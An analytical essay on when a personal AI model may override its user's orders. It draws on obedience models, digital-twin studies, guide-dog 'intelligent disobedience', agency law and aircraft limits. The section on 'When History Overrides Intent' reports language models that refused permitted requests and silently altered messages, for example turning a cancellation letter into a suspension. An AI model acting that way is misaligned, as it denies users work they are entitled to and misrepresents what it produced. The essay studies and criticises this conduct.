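To override Ana for her own good, an assistant would have to choose better than she would after it had told her everything it knows. An assistant that has learned from two years of her bookings, messages and complaints may be able to do this, since it could recognise an order she will regret, as an old friend might. The case for letting it override her depends heavily on how well it can tell a mistaken order from one that only looks strange, and on what happens when it can't tell them apart.

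### An assistant that learns from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a mathematical model in which a person gives a robot a series of orders. "Robot" here means any autonomous system, so the model also fits a personal assistant. The assistant and its user both aim to satisfy her preferences, but only she knows what they are. Each option has features, such as its price and the hours it takes. The option's value to her is the sum of these features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. One of Ana's weights is *v*, the number of dollars she would pay to avoid an hour of travel. The assistant can see the features but has to infer the weights from her orders.

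The user in the model is "noisily rational", which means she usually orders the best option but sometimes slips, and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The probability that she orders an option is proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is the option's value to her and *β* is how erratic she is. When *β* is close to zero, she always orders the best option, and when it is very large, her orders are random. If an hour is worth $60 to Ana, the direct flight is $140 better for her than the one-stop. She would order it 94% of the time if *β* were $50, but only 67% if *β* were $200.

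Milli and colleagues define an assistant's obedience as the probability that it follows its user's order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra value the user can expect from what it does, compared with what she ordered. This advantage is zero whenever the assistant obeys, so it must sometimes disobey to do better than an assistant that always obeys.

The ideal assistant in the model starts with some beliefs about the user's weights, updates them after each order, and picks the option that is best for her given its average estimate of those weights. Suppose it considers *v* equally likely to be $10 or $60, and *β* is $100. Someone whose hour is worth $10 would order the direct flight by mistake 25% of the time, and someone whose hour is worth $60 would order it 80% of the time. So when Ana orders it, the assistant becomes 76% confident that *v* is $60. Its average estimate of *v* is now $48,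 which is above the $32 at which the two flights are equally good, so it obeys.

Suppose Ana's earlier bookings had made the assistant 90% confident that she valued an hour of her time at only $10. After the same order, its average estimate is $23, and it books the one-stop flight. In this model, an order is evidence about what the user wants, and enough earlier evidence can outweigh it.

Milli and colleagues prove that the ideal assistant never does worse, on average, than a blindly obedient one, because it can always follow its user's order and departs from it only when it expects her to gain. They also prove that blind obedience is the best policy only for a user who never makes mistakes. As the assistant learns more exactly how a user weighs her preferences, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her. An erratic user has the most to gain eventually, but the gain takes longer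 to arrive because the assistant learns less from each of her orders.

So an assistant can, in principle, serve its user by disobeying her. But these results assume that the assistant's model includes everything she cares about.

### When the model lacks something the user cares about

Suppose Ana is afraid of propeller planes, and the assistant's model of her includes only price and hours. She orders a seat on a jet that costs $90 more than a propeller plane and takes just as long. If the model also assumes that nobody likes paying more, her order can't be explained by any value of *v*, the amount she would pay to save an hour. The assistant treats the order as a mistake and books the propeller plane. It will do the same next month, because the model has no variable for her fear, so the fear can't be inferred from further orders.

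Milli and colleagues simulated this problem with users who chose among ten options. Some assistants had models that left out features the users cared about, while others had models with extra features that made no difference to the users. Assistants with missing features disobeyed too often and could leave users worse off than blind obedience would have. Assistants with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than blind obedience. It is therefore much safer for an assistant to consider too many features than too few.

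The assistants in these simulations were simpler than the ideal one. They had no initial beliefs about the user and adopted whichever weights best explained her orders so far. This made them more cautious at the start. Milli and colleagues prove that if any assistant that acts on an estimate of the user's weights would follow her first order, this kind does too. Its choices also stay the same if it misjudges how erratic she is, unlike the ideal assistant's.

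The simpler assistant should follow almost any first order, and this gives it a way to check its model. During a trial period, it obeys every order but also works out what it would have done if that order had been the only one it had received. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should go on obeying. Ana's orders for jets would fail this check immediately. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

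Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience". This advice suits personal assistants because people have many possible reasons for an order. Ana might want to support a bookshop or have her hotel room ready at six in the morning. An assistant built on a language model has some advantage, since its training data includes accounts of people who fear propeller planes, and it could guess that Ana is one of them. But it can't be sure, and such a guess is a reason to do as she says or to ask her.

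In the model, the assistant cannot ask the user what she wants. The model also assigns no value to deciding for oneself, so a correct override does the user no harm. Her weights never change, and she gives orders as if no one would second-guess them. If Ana knew that the assistant might overrule her, she would probably exaggerate ("direct, whatever it costs"), and the assistant would then overestimate what she would pay.

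The model also leaves out systematic mistakes, and this omission matters even more for decisions about money. It treats mistakes as random noise, but the Medicare patients who chose poor drug plans tended to make the same mistake of giving too much weight to the premium. An assistant that learned from their choices under the model's assumption would conclude that they liked low premiums and would keep choosing poor plans for them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not noisily rational and that other models of human error need study.

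### Eighty mistakes and ninety false alarms

An example with invented figures shows how much it matters whether the assistant can ask. Suppose a user gives 1,000 orders, of which 100 are mistakes. The assistant flags 80 of the mistakes and 90 of the 900 sound orders. Correcting a mistake gains her $50, changing a sound order loses her $50, and answering a question takes $2 worth of her time and attention.

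| What the assistant does | Gain from corrected mistakes | Loss from changed sound orders | Cost of questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Overrides every flagged order | $4,000 | $4,500 | $0 | −$500 |
| Asks about every flagged order | $4,000 | $0 | $340 | $3,660 |

An assistant that catches 80% of mistakes and leaves 90% of sound orders alone still raises more false alarms than correct ones, because there are nine times as many sound orders as mistakes. Overriding therefore leaves the user worse off than obeying. If more than one order in nine were a mistake, overriding would be better than obeying, but asking would still be better than overriding.

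Overriding saves the $340 that asking would cost, but it spoils 90 sound orders, so it beats asking only if each wrong override costs less than about $3.78 ($340 / 90). Some wrong substitutions cost that little, such as one brand of bin bag for another. But if a wrong override costs $50, at least 96% of the flags must be right for overriding to do as well as asking a $2 question.

An assistant might reach 96% by flagging only the most obvious slips, such as a second order for the same kettle a minute after the first. In cases like that, acting without asking can come out ahead in the calculation, but the calculation still omits whatever the user loses by not deciding for herself.

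The table's figures also depend on her always answering correctly. If she wrongly confirmed half of her flagged mistakes, asking would still gain her $1,660. Even if she confirmed all of them, she would lose only the $340 she spent on answering, less than the $500 she would lose if the assistant overrode her. The $2 might be too low for someone who gets questions all day.

### How well families predict what patients want

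Doctors often need to know what a patient would want when the patient can't tell them. Most American states direct them to someone close to the patient, known as a surrogate, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. Researchers can test surrogates by describing an imaginary illness to a patient and her surrogate, then separately asking the patient which treatments she would accept and the surrogate to predict her answers.

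*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imaginary situations. The surrogates predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and pairs who had already discussed the patient's wishes did no better than pairs who hadn't.

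Studies differ on whether discussing people's wishes beforehand helps others predict them. The studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares had a median agreement of 71%. One of them, a 1994 study of 50 pairs, linked earlier discussion to much better predictions. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners, describes research in which people who had planned for such decisions knew no more about their partners' wishes than people who had not.

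Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, asked whether a computer could predict patients' treatment preferences as well as their surrogates could. They tried a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that everyone would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise nobody would. In the situations where they could compare the rule with the surrogates, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, who had known the patients for years, were right 78.4% of the time.

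*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* shows how a prediction can be accurate and still nearly useless. When the choice was between a drug and no treatment, surrogates correctly predicted the choices of 192 of 200 patients. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been more accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused it.

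An assistant deciding whether to override its user faces a similar problem. It has reason to interfere only when an order looks odd, unlike what most people would ask for, and general knowledge of what people want helps least with such orders.

However, the patients' relatives were guessing about comas and ventilators, which neither they nor the patients had experienced. An assistant that has handled 300 grocery orders for someone has far more relevant evidence about that person's next order. It might also detect patterns that the person's family would miss.

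### Digital twins of real people

Researchers have tested whether software can make good use of so much evidence. They give a language model a large amount of information about a real person, tell it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. They call a model set up this way a digital twin.

The most encouraging results come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, who each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and then answered surveys. In the study's latest version, the Anthropic model Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict how each person had answered 150 questions on topics such as politics, religion and family. The model was not given the answers it had to predict.

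The twins were right 72.8% of the time. Twins given only people's demographic details, such as age, sex and race, were right 60.4% of the time, and picking the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 79.5% of the time, so the twins came quite close to the participants' own consistency.

The participants also played five games with real money, in which they decided how much to share or risk. The interviews and surveys didn't help predict these decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by an average of 0.29, while predicting the average choice for every participant would have been off by 0.28. Park and colleagues attribute this to "hyper-rationality", meaning that the choices the twins predicted were closer to the most profitable ones than people's real choices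 were. A twin with this bias would predict that Ana wants the $260 flight.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had less success in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins by giving a language model people's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested them in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by how close it was to the person's real answer, so a prediction one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

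Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was about 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' answers were closer to the uninformed model's than to those of the people they were imitating. Park and colleagues used a newer model and interviews and found the opposite in their survey, so this weakness may be partly temporary.

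Other researchers have found the same gap between predicting people on average and predicting one person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined 12 behavioural experiments. In one, the twins reproduced the effect of a change of wording on people's choices, but barely predicted who would answer higher or lower than others shown the same wording. Across the experiments, the median correlation for these individual differences was 0.028. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same for personality tests. Many of the models tested had low average errors because they stayed close to what people usually answer.

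Shopping is closer to what assistants do. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers closely matched human ones on whether to buy anything, scoring 0.9 out of 1. But they chose different products, and 45% of their selections were duplicates, compared with 23% among the human shoppers. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) used the behaviour of 1,000 Facebook users and a separate experiment to compare the choices AI agents made for people with the choices those people made themselves. The agents' choices were more conventional and less varied.

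These percentages don't measure how many of an assistant's flags would be right, but they give little reason to expect 96%. The direction of the errors also matters, because if an assistant's picture of Ana is more ordinary and more careful with money than she is, the orders it flags will often be the ones that reflect her own tastes.

Better models may close much of the remaining gap. But people's answers change, even within two weeks, so a perfect record of what Ana used to want wouldn't fully predict what she wants now. Her latest order is usually the most recent evidence of that.

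### When past habits outweigh a present request

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what assistants do when a user changes her mind. The simulated user was an executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. She and the assistant discussed whether that had been right over ten rounds of conversation. If the conversation had supported the removal, she then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. If it had moved towards bringing Alex back, she asked for an announcement that the company would look for someone else.

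Yang ran this 270 times with six language models. They wrote a usable message 197 times, and in the other runs they refused or held it back while they questioned the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered the message in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so evidently the requests alone did not make them refuse or hold back.

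Holding back the email was a refusal, and the executive could still have written it without help. But 71 of the 197 messages contained unrequested changes, mostly added apologies or conciliatory phrases. In a second scenario, a founder who had been planning to take a company public decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses conveyed that decision properly. Another 36 announced a pause, a delay or a plan to resume later, which the founder had not decided.

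Yang then tested whether people would notice. Each of 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and wrote a letter promoting it with an AI assistant. After another investor pulled out, the participants decided to withdraw completely and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. The full text appeared on the screen, but nothing marked the change.

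Of these 60 people, 45 sent the altered letter and seven sent a real cancellation. Of the 60 who got the letter they had asked for, 53 sent it. People who received the altered letter were no more likely than the others to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision. Eleven of the 45 who sent the altered letter said afterwards that they still meant to cancel.

This was a clear override, although the researcher had scripted it, and it shows again how little a final approval screen can protect a user. It also resembles the ideal assistant's decision to book Ana's one-stop flight because of her earlier bookings. But the mathematical assistant at least had a measure of how reliable its evidence was, while the language models had only a conversation in which the user said one thing and then clearly said another.

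An assistant might reasonably hesitate here, since the executive gave no reason for the reversal and a good colleague might well have asked what had changed. In another group, the assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view or proceed. Asking reduced the share who sent a letter to 61%, compared with 88% of those whose assistant simply complied, but every letter they sent was a real cancellation. Yang concludes that assistants should ask such questions only when the stakes are high enough, and should otherwise follow the user's present instruction.

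### "You would agree if you thought about it"

A provider might defend an override by claiming that the user would have agreed to it if she had thought about it. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and Enoch considers two objections to it. One is that consent is a power, which has no effect unless someone uses it. A runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. The other is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. If an unconscious patient would accept a blood transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already justifies the transfusion.

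Enoch still thinks that hypothetical consent can matter. If two unconscious patients would benefit equally from a transfusion, but one is a Christian Scientist deeply committed to refusing it, it seems to make at least some moral difference that only the other would have agreed. As for the second objection, a patient might agree because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor doesn't have to know which. If the transfusion is permissible whatever her reason would have been, then the fact that she would agree itself helps justify it.

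This reply works for the conditions "if she were conscious" and "if she knew". Enoch suspects that it works less well for "if she were rational", because asking what a rational person would accept already means asking which reasons are good.

"If you thought about it" could mean that Ana would choose the one-stop flight if she knew it was $160 cheaper, and the assistant can find that out by telling her. It could also mean that she would choose it if she were sensible about money, in which case the provider is attributing its own opinion to her. Even if she heard about the fare, thought for an hour and still wanted the direct flight, the provider could say that she hadn't thought about it properly.

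Ana has also said what she wants, unlike the unconscious patient. Enoch discusses a version of Mill's bridge in which the walker refuses to be held back, but in that version, too, nobody can explain the danger in time. Even a correct prediction of what Ana would accept is much more relevant to authenticity than to sovereignty.

The provider might point out that users are often happy with the result, but an override can itself produce that approval. In Yang's experiment, 34 of the 45 people who sent the altered letter later said they wanted to suspend the investment, but so did 26 of the 60 whose assistant had written exactly what they asked for. Many of the 34 would probably have changed their minds anyway, and Yang can't tell whether the others noticed the change and agreed with it or came to accept it only after the letter had gone.

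Hypothetical consent is more useful when the user has left a decision open and nobody can reach her. Suppose Ana is on a plane without internet access when the airline cancels her next flight. One seat is left on the evening flight, and she could cancel the booking without charge. She has given no instruction about this, but the assistant has good reason to think she would want the seat, so it can make the booking and tell her when she lands.

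## When the reason is danger instead of cost

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey commands that would put their handlers in danger. If a blind woman at a kerb tells her dog to go forward and the dog sees a car coming, it stays where it is. Few people would say this violates her autonomy, even though the dog has knowingly disobeyed a clear command. It would be hard to defend an assistant that did the same only to save Ana $160.

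Researchers call the dog's behaviour intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should be capable of it too, and describes five steps a system could follow. The system keeps standing goals, such as the user's safety. It works out what she wants now, infers how she plans to get it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with those goals. If it does, the system "mediates", which can mean asking her a question, proposing another plan or, if necessary, overriding the command.

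Mirsky also sets out six levels of autonomy, with an example of disobedience at each:

| Level | What the system does alone | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond a fixed routine | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| 1 | Supports what a person is doing | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
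| 2 | Well-defined parts of a task | A robot vacuum refuses to go on cleaning with a small animal in its path |
| 3 | Whole tasks in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Everything, within set constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Everything | A farm management system switches to a type of plant outside its original mission |

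The guide dog is at level 2 when it refuses to move and at level 3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle.

These levels measure how much a system does alone, not how good its reasons are. The vacuum has an excellent reason to disobey, but the grammar checker has a poor one, because a lawyer who dismissed the correction may have wanted exactly that wording. The grammar checker also fits badly with Mirsky's own description of level 1, in which the user decides whether to accept a correction. Mirsky proposes safeguards, including clearly defined boundaries and ultimate control by human designers. But the designers of a personal assistant work for its provider, so their control does little to keep Ana in control.

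### A game for the dog and its handler

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the scene at the kerb as a mathematical game. The handler, called the leader, proposes an action, and the dog, called the follower, obeys or disobeys. If the follower obeys, the action happens. If it disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again.

The leader can recognise an action that would reach her goal, but only the follower can tell which of the other actions are harmful. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm, and either event ends the game. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking any other.

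Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe path to the goal exists, two players who play optimally will reach it in a finite number of moves, even though the leader can't force any action. If there is no safe path, they end up in a "safety trap", where the follower keeps blocking harmful proposals and the leader never reaches the goal.

Because the follower earns a point for each harm it blocks, it would prefer a safety trap to a safe arrival. It lets the leader reach the goal only because she can keep proposing the action that gets her there, and it would lose a point each time it refused. A provider that judged its assistant by the number of dangers it averted would create a similar incentive.

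The game supports refusing, because the follower can block an action but never replace it with another. The result also holds only if the follower recognises every hazard and nothing else changes while it refuses. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real streets change and that real AI systems make mistakes.

### What makes danger different

The guide dog's refusal is easy to defend because the harm would be severe and permanent, there is no time for discussion, and the handler doesn't know about the car. A driver who swerved to miss her might also hurt somebody else. These features don't always occur together, and they don't all support the same kind of intervention.

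The more severe the possible harm, the less sure an assistant needs to be before refusing. Suppose a mistaken refusal causes Ana $50 worth of trouble, and a correct one prevents a harm that she would pay $1 million to avoid. Refusing is then better for her on average than obeying if the assistant is right about the danger more than about once in 20,000 times. But severity alone doesn't justify refusing. If Ana asks her assistant to book a parachute jump, it should book it, because she already knows she could die.

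Whether a loss is irreversible matters mostly when the loss is also severe. A cinema ticket that Ana can't return is a permanent loss of $12, which is no reason to disobey her. Deleting the only copy of her wedding photographs endangers nobody, but an assistant should check with her first.

When a request is dangerous, the most important fact is often one the user doesn't know. Suppose Ana, in bed on a freezing morning, tells her assistant to start her car to warm it up. A sensor shows that the garage door is shut, so the exhaust could fill the garage and seep into the house. The assistant should leave the engine off and tell her why. If she answers that the sensor is faulty and the car is parked in the street, most of the reason for refusing disappears.

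The assistant has time to ask about the car because the engine does no harm while it is off. It lacks that time only when waiting is dangerous. Suppose Ana has told the assistant to keep the heating on all night, and at three in the morning the boiler starts leaking carbon monoxide. The assistant should turn the boiler off and wake her. This overrides her instruction, but she can reverse it with one tap once she is awake and knows about the leak.

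Some financial losses share several of these features. Suppose a caller claiming to be from Ana's bank persuades her to move her $40,000 in savings to a "safe" account, and the assistant finds the account number on a list of known frauds.

| Instruction | Severe? | Hard to undo? | Does Ana lack a key fact? | Is waiting dangerous? | Are others at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the $420 direct flight | No | Depends on the fare | Not once she knows both fares | No | No |
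| Book a parachute jump | Yes | Yes | No | No | Hardly |
| Start the car in a closed garage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone else at home |
| Keep the leaking boiler on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone else at home |
| Send $40,000 to a fraudster | Yes | Usually | Yes | No | No |

The transfer is more like the closed garage than the flight, although only money is at stake. The assistant should hold the transfer and show her the warning. A rule that allowed disobedience for safety but never for money would wrongly forbid this. It would also allow too much, since it could let the assistant refuse to book the parachute jump.

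### Declining a booking and cancelling one

Suppose Ana asks for a flight to an island where forecasters expect a hurricane the next night. The assistant could tell her about the forecast and decline to book. If she already had a ticket, the assistant could cancel it for the same reason, but a mistake would then do more harm. Perhaps Ana is going to bring out her mother, who lives alone on the island, before the storm. If the assistant declines to book, Ana loses ten minutes buying the ticket herself. If it cancels her ticket and the flight then sells out, she may not reach her mother in time.

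Refusing can be dangerous too. If Ana were already on the island and asked for the last seat out, an assistant that refused because of the weather would leave her in the hurricane's path. In Hornig and Mirsky's game, the leader is no worse off after a refusal, but in a real storm the delay can put the user in more danger. A refusal is also more serious for someone who relies on the assistant because she can't use the airline's website, since declining to book may have the same effect as forbidding the trip.

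An assistant can sometimes find a safer way to the user's own goal. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested this with five simulated drones, each sent to a destination on a grid with ten hazard zones. Drones that ignored the hazards reached an average of 2 to 3 of the five destinations. Those that stopped at a hazard and waited for new orders reached 2 to 2.5, and those that looked for a way round reached 4 to 4.5. Neither of these last two groups ever entered a hazard zone.

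So a detour can serve the user better than obeying or refusing. But the simulated user cared only about the destination and the energy spent getting there, whereas Ana may have a reason for her route. Unless she left the route up to the assistant, it should suggest the detour and let her decide.

### When somebody else would be hurt

Ana can accept a risk to herself, but not on a stranger's behalf. Suppose she tells her assistant to sell an old child car seat, and it finds that the manufacturer has recalled the seat because the buckle can open in a crash. The assistant should decline to advertise the seat, even if she knows about the recall and insists. It has no reason to go further, for example by throwing the seat away.

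In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They propose that a user may overrule a machine's refusal if it protects only her, but not if it protects people nearby, who can't consent to the risk as she can. They also want the machine to give reasons for every refusal, so that she can tell when it is wrong.

Other parts of their scheme are less convincing. They would let a user overrule an assistant's refusal to do something illegal or unethical if, after a dialogue, she understands what she is doing and accepts liability. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The recipients can't consent to being tricked either, so the argument about consent should protect them too.

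They also say that a user may overrule a refusal based on efficiency only in an emergency. They are thinking of machines with several duties, such as a cleaning robot that leaves a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor. The rule may suit a shared machine, but Ana's assistant works only for her, and applying the rule to it would give her less say over her airfare than over her safety.

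Slavkovik and colleagues generally let users overrule refusals that protect only themselves, yet they say that the guide dog's handler should not be able to force the dog into the road. One way to reconcile these positions is to say that the handler hasn't accepted the risk because, like the man on Mill's bridge, she doesn't know about it.

### Speed limits in European cars

Speeding endangers other people, so the argument about consent seems to favour cars that enforce the speed limit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) instead requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the limit and alerts the driver when she exceeds it. The system must not prevent her from going faster, and she can switch it off, though it comes back on the next time she starts the car. Drivers must also be able to override automatic emergency braking.

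This is partly because the car may be wrong. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) notes that signs can be missing, damaged or ambiguous, and therefore keeps the driver responsible. A system can pass the road test if it identifies the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the distance. A car that enforced a wrong limit could be dangerous. Truck News' *Fleets cite safety, financial gains with intelligent speed assist* describes trucks on a slip road being held to the limit of a parallel street. One operator considered an override button important because the system can take several seconds to register a new limit.

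Systems that actively limit speed seem to work better than warnings. *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024), published by the European road safety group ETSC, reports on a trial with 500 city vehicles. Active limiting cut by 64% the time they spent more than 11 mph over the speed limit. But the city owned those vehicles and could decide how its employees drove them.

Drivers often switch off systems they don't trust. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) reports a survey of almost 13,500 people in which 30.7% switched off lane keeping, which they trusted little, but only 12.8% switched off adaptive cruise control, which they trusted more. Speed assistance that turns back on whenever the car starts may help with the drivers who need it most. In a survey reported by Work Truck, frequent speeders were 20% less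 likely than other drivers to accept speed assistance, but just as likely to say they would leave it on if their car had it.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether pilots should be able to override a safety limit. In both companies' modern airliners, computers process the pilot's commands before the control surfaces move. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, explains that Airbus sets "hard" limits. For example, its pilots can't subject the aircraft to more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, although the structure can probably withstand about 3.8. Boeing's 777 has "soft" limits. As the pilot approaches one, warnings go off and the controls get heavier, but she can pull harder and exceed it.

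John Lauber of Airbus argued that hard limits help pilots in an emergency. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the aircraft will climb at the best angle without stalling. Ron Rogers of the American pilots' union replied that excessive force damages an aircraft less than hitting the ground does. Evans describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew recovered from the dive at more than 5 G, which tore off parts of the tail, and landed in San Francisco. Lauber thought an Airbus would never have entered the dive.

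Rogers wanted a button that would allow an extra half G with each press. Lauber objected that there were no data for training pilots to use it, and that the extra force could cause a stall.

Accident records support having limits but don't show which kind is better. Airbus (2023) reports that accidents in which pilots lose control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with such protection. Those airliners include the Boeing 777 and 787, so the figure doesn't compare hard limits with soft ones. Newer aircraft are also better in other ways, which may explain part of the fall.

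Both companies limit a few physical quantities that pilots know about in advance, and neither lets the computer choose a different destination. A provider could copy either design. With a soft limit, Ana's $40,000 transfer might trigger a warning and an hour's delay, which she could end by confirming that she had called her bank on its published number. A hard limit would block the transfer whatever she said. *Accident Rates*, Airbus's record, covers more than 257 million flights by this generation of aircraft up to the end of 2023, but no assistant has a comparable record of judging its user's instructions.

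### Whether safety covers a cheeseburger

Almost any choice affects someone's health or safety a little, so a provider could use danger as a reason to override any choice it disapproved of. If Ana ordered a cheeseburger, her assistant could order a salad instead to protect her heart. Severe harms make this problem worse, because even a tiny risk of one can outweigh the benefits of a choice. Every taxi ride carries a tiny risk of death, and an assistant that gave that risk enough weight would never book one.

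*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a resident called Mohammed, who has respiratory problems and depression. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag, but it offers him chewing gum instead. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke and refuses, because smoking conflicts with the goal of protecting his health.

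The home forbids smoking, which may be a good enough reason for the robot not to bring Mohammed cigarettes. But the robot's reasoning about his health would equally justify refusing to bring him a slice of cake. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that Mohammed might prefer to smoke if the choice were his, and that the bag might only contain a phone. OpenAI's safety router raised a similar worry, as it covered more conversations than the company had first suggested.

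The best reply is to look for the features of danger, whatever the reason is called. One cheeseburger does no serious harm, and Ana knows what is in it. A thousand might harm her, but eating them takes years, so the assistant has plenty of time to raise the subject and she has plenty of time to tell it to stop. But if she is allergic to peanuts and the restaurant has just started putting peanut butter in its sauce, the same order could kill her. The assistant should hold the order and tell her about the sauce.

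People will still disagree about how severe a harm has to be, and the provider will usually decide. It could at least publish a list of the dangers for which its assistant may disobey, as Airbus does with its flight limits. Users could then object before the assistant refused them anything, and a provider would find it awkward to defend listing a minor danger like eating cheeseburgers alongside a serious one like carbon monoxide.

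## What human agents owe the people they act for, and what the law asks of AI agents

Travel agents, stockbrokers and estate agents also spend other people's money, and sometimes think a client is making a mistake. Over centuries, courts have developed fairly strict rules about what agents may do in that situation. These rules mostly agree with what the arguments about autonomy and human error suggest for Ana's assistant.

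### A travel agent who knows better

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. American agency law comes mostly from court decisions, which the Restatement (Third) of Agency organizes into rules that judges widely follow. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control.

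An agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do it. He must stay within that authority and comply with all her lawful instructions. He also owes her loyalty, so he may not take a material benefit from a third party for work he does for her unless she consents. Her consent counts only if he has told her everything that would reasonably affect her decision, and it must concern a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction.

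Suppose Ana asks Tom, a travel agent, for the $420 direct flight, and he books the $260 flight with one stop because he thinks she will thank him. Tom has no actual authority to do this, because Ana told him to book something else. If the ticket is non-refundable and she has to buy the direct flight as well, she loses $260. Tom would normally have to repay it, and his good intentions are no defence. If the airline paid him a bonus for selling seats on the slower flight, he was also disloyal, and she could claim the bonus.

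Tom might reply that he was only interpreting Ana's request, as agents often have to. Under the rule reproduced in Open Casebook, an agent's authority includes doing whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows that the principal gives a word an unusual meaning, he must use that meaning. So if Ana has always said "direct" when she meant "no more than one stop", Tom could book the cheaper flight. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, adds that an agent must read instructions as the principal would wish when the agent decides how to act. An assistant that followed Ana's old bookings instead of what she had just told it would fail that test.

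An agent who overrides a client's instructions risks having to cover any loss without being entitled to any gain. Suppose a client tells her stockbroker to buy $5,000 of shares in a brewery, and he instead buys an index fund with lower fees. If the fund falls, he will probably have to compensate her for the loss. If it rises, she can approve the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, and keep the gain.

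If Ana's own conduct led the airline to reasonably believe that Tom could book for her, he had "apparent authority" and she may have to pay for the ticket it sold him. She then has to recover the money from Tom. This rule protects sellers, who can't hear what clients tell their agents, but the client gets her money back only if there is someone she can recover it from.

Tom may tell his principal about the cheaper flight and advise her to take it. An agent must make reasonable efforts to give his principal facts that he has reason to know she would want, and most people would want to hear about a saving of $160. Tom may also stop acting for her, as long as he lets her know, but he may not substitute his own choice for hers.

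### Tomatoes at Weymouth

Agents have a little more freedom in an emergency. Under the American Law Institute's previous Restatement, from 1958, an agent could go beyond his instructions if something unforeseen happened that they didn't cover and he had no practical way to reach his principal. Even then, he could do only what he reasonably thought necessary to prevent a substantial loss to her.

English courts have a similar doctrine, and they enforce the condition about communication. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), the company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London when bad weather and then a strike delayed them at Weymouth. The tomatoes were going bad, so the company sold them locally. The Court of Appeal made the company compensate the owner because it could have contacted him and asked what he wanted.

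An assistant will seldom meet that condition unless its user is offline. Even then, a chance to save Ana $160 isn't an emergency, because she would lose only money she had already decided to spend.

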